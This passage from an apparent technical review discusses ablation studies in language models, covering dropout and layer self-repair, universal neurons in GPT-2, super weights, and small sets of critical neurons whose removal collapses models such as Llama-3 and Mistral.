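Patrawala and colleagues also tested whether a layer responds to the previous layer's output or whether the two just tend to write in opposite directions. They scaled the first layer's addition up or down before the second layer read it. When they doubled the addition, the second layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the second layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the network. This resembles self-repair, but they warn that it may have a separate cause.

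They suggest that the exceptions may be due to architecture, since both GPT-2 and Phi-3 have dropout after their attention and MLP layers. Dropout might discourage a layer from learning to remove what an earlier layer wrote. Suppose a layer writes 9 to one coordinate and the next layer is supposed to cancel it. At a dropout rate of 0.1, dropout scales the 9 to 10 if it keeps it. The next layer then writes −10, which becomes −11.1 if kept and 0 if dropped. This leaves an error of −1.1 nine times out of ten and the whole 10 the rest of the time. Without dropout, the next layer could write −9 and cancel the value exactly.

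However, the comparison has several problems:

- It isn't clear which of the Phi models had dropout in pretraining.
- GPT-2 may have had too little training. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and began to appear only after about 0.5 trillion tokens.
- GPT-2 also differs from most of the other models in size and architecture.
- Phi's textbook-like training material could affect how its layers interact.

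Training length can't explain the Phi result, because Microsoft trained even the smallest Phi-3 model on 3.3 trillion tokens. Phi is therefore the more interesting of the two exceptions, but its dropout rate is less certain.

GPT-2's later layers correct earlier ones to some extent. Rushing and Nanda found erasure neurons in GPT-2 Small, and Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the score of the right name. If dropout had any effect, it reduced the systematic correction between neighboring layers without eliminating erasure elsewhere. Testing this would require training the same model with and without residual dropout for well over half a trillion tokens.

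Removing a layer looks less harmful when the next layer would have cancelled part of its output anyway, which is one form of self-repair. If dropout discourages this cancellation, a model trained without it could show more self-repair of this kind, even if it has fewer backup components.

### Removing groups of neurons from GPT-2

Ablating a head or a layer doesn't show what happens when a model loses a single neuron. A layer might be replaceable even though one of its neurons is essential, because replacing the layer's output with a typical value can preserve a constant signal that the neuron provides.

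In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ablated neurons in the five Stanford replicas of GPT-2 Small, all trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. They first identified universal neurons with much the same correlation test that Gurnee and colleagues used. These made up 4.7% of neurons a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

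The researchers found that setting the activations of all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating non-universal neurons had little effect. Universal neurons in the first layer mattered much more than those in later layers. Wang and colleagues similarly found that ablating any one MLP layer except the first did little harm to GPT-2 Small's performance on names.

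The contrast between universal and other neurons is hard to interpret because the comparison group is unclear. Nandan and colleagues call it a control group in one place and all the non-universal neurons in another. If they really removed about 95% of the neurons with little effect, the result would be very surprising and would need to be replicated.

The study also doesn't show how GPT-2 responds to losing one neuron, since the researchers removed hundreds or thousands at a time. Others have ablated single entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they were studying the model's confidence and didn't search for neurons that the model can't do without.

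### One weight or a few neurons

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single weight from a newer model could increase its perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to guessing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Apple's summary of the research, *The “Super Weight”*, gives the example of Llama-7B, which produced gibberish after losing one of its roughly 7 billion weights.

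These super weights are in the second linear map of an MLP layer, so each connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. Setting that neuron's activation to zero would break the same connection.

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) ablated neurons more directly. They gave each model the token that marks the start of a text and found the early MLP layer where extreme activations first appear. They then switched off the five most active neurons in that layer by zeroing their incoming weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on super weights. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25%.

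| Model | What the researchers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5 neurons | 77.4% | 29.1% | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B | 5 neurons | 85.8% | 28.6% | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5 neurons | 86.3% | 26.6% | Oh and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 weights | 80.8% | 25.1% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 80.3% | 25.6% | Subramanian and colleagues |
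| OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 60.6% | 27.0% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| OLMo-7B | 2 weights | 73.3% | 60.5% | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 weights | 81.9% | 34.3% | Subramanian and colleagues |

After ablation, OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy, but its perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,000. A model can still pick the best of four answers when it can no longer write a sensible sentence.

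When Oh and colleagues switched off all but the top five of the roughly 14,000 neurons in one layer of Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 73.0% to 71.0%. Switching off only those five reduced it to 39.4%.

These neurons probably matter because attention depends on them, not because they store a lot of knowledge. They write extreme values to the residual stream at the first token, where idle attention heads put most of their weight. Without those values, the heads shift their weight to other tokens, which disrupts the processing of the rest of the sequence.

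If this is right, zero ablation exaggerates how much information the neurons carry. Their extreme values barely change from text to text, so replacing each one with its usual value at the first token should do much less harm than setting it to zero. An average over all tokens wouldn't work as well, because the neurons take extreme values at very few tokens.

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found no effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily an important one. The result leaves open whether these models are robust, because the researchers did not look for the weights that produce extreme activations in them.

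### Units that cover for one another

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) broke instruction-tuned versions of several of the same models. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed units from the top of the list until the model failed. All 21 models failed after losing between 3 and 45 units. The models came from the Llama-3, Gemma, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families, along with some DeepSeek models built on Llama and Qwen.

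The paper calls these units neurons, but most of them appear to be coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the second linear map, which are the same kind of unit that residual dropout removes. Zeroing units earlier in the MLP layer did less damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing the top ten of these earlier units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 16.5.

In two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units:

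| Units removed | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Each of the four units seems almost irrelevant when removed alone, because the others are enough to keep the model working. This is a clear case of redundancy in models that Meta probably trained without dropout. Ablating units one at a time can therefore mislead, since a researcher who did that would have dismissed all four.

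Qin and colleagues argue that the critical units aren't merely outliers, because the results were the same at three levels of numerical precision. This consistency rules out rounding errors, but not the extreme activations described by Oh and colleagues. Ranking units by how much their activations change also tends to favor units with large activations.

### Would dropout make these models less fragile?

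Dropout penalizes dependence on a single connection. At a rate of 0.1, residual dropout would remove a critical output coordinate at the first token in about a tenth of training passages, and hidden-activation dropout would do the same to a critical neuron. A model that collapsed each time would have a very high training loss, so training should favor some kind of backup.

This protection might not extend to losing several units at once, because dropout at 0.1 would remove a given set of four output coordinates together only once in 10,000 passages. The two small Llama models already tolerate losing one, two or three of their critical units, so they may have most of the protection that ordinary dropout would provide.

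Oh and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-medium withstood their ablations better than Phi-3-mini, and they suggest that dropout combined with longer pretraining kept Phi-3-medium from relying too heavily on a few neurons. But Microsoft didn't publish the dropout settings, and the two models share the same dropout modules. If Microsoft used dropout in both, it didn't prevent Phi-3-mini from failing after losing six weights. Phi-3-medium is also nearly four times as large and was trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for Phi-3-mini.

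Google's Gemma-2 models resisted the attack even better, losing almost no accuracy when Oh and colleagues switched off every neuron in the targeted layer. This is probably because Gemma-2 normalizes the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how extreme that output can be. The models also don't direct unusual amounts of attention to the first token. A change in architecture can therefore remove this weakness without dropout.

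The most direct evidence that dropout helps a model withstand ablation comes from a fine-tuning experiment in *House of Cards*. While fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* randomly zeroed the incoming weights of the top five neurons, at a rate that fell steadily from 0.8 to zero. It compared these models with others fine-tuned in the same way but without this dropout. The fine-tuning used LoRA and DoRA, two common methods that train small additions to a model's weights. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks with the top three neurons switched off.

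| Model | Fine-tuning method | Without dropout on these weights | With dropout on these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA | 40.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | DoRA | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7B | DoRA | 56.4% | 73.3% |

Dropout helped in all four cases, and with DoRA it nearly eliminated the damage. Llama-3-8B scored 76.4% before the attack and 72.7% after. This shows that a model can learn to work without its most critical neurons, and that the protection remains after dropout is turned off.

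But the researchers applied a very high dropout rate to the weights they planned to attack, whereas early language models such as GPT-2 typically applied a rate of 0.1 to every layer's output. The result with LoRA on Llama-3-8B was also much weaker, so even targeted dropout doesn't guarantee protection.

None of these studies searched for critical neurons or weights in GPT-2 or OPT. In the 6-billion-parameter models that Ahmadian and colleagues trained, residual dropout at 0.1 didn't reduce the number of outlier coordinates, but nobody reported removing the neurons that produce them. Applying Oh and colleagues' attack to those models would show whether ordinary dropout makes a model depend less on its extreme values. Testing the Stanford replicas could also show whether a model with a known dropout rate can fail in this way, though they have no counterpart trained without dropout.
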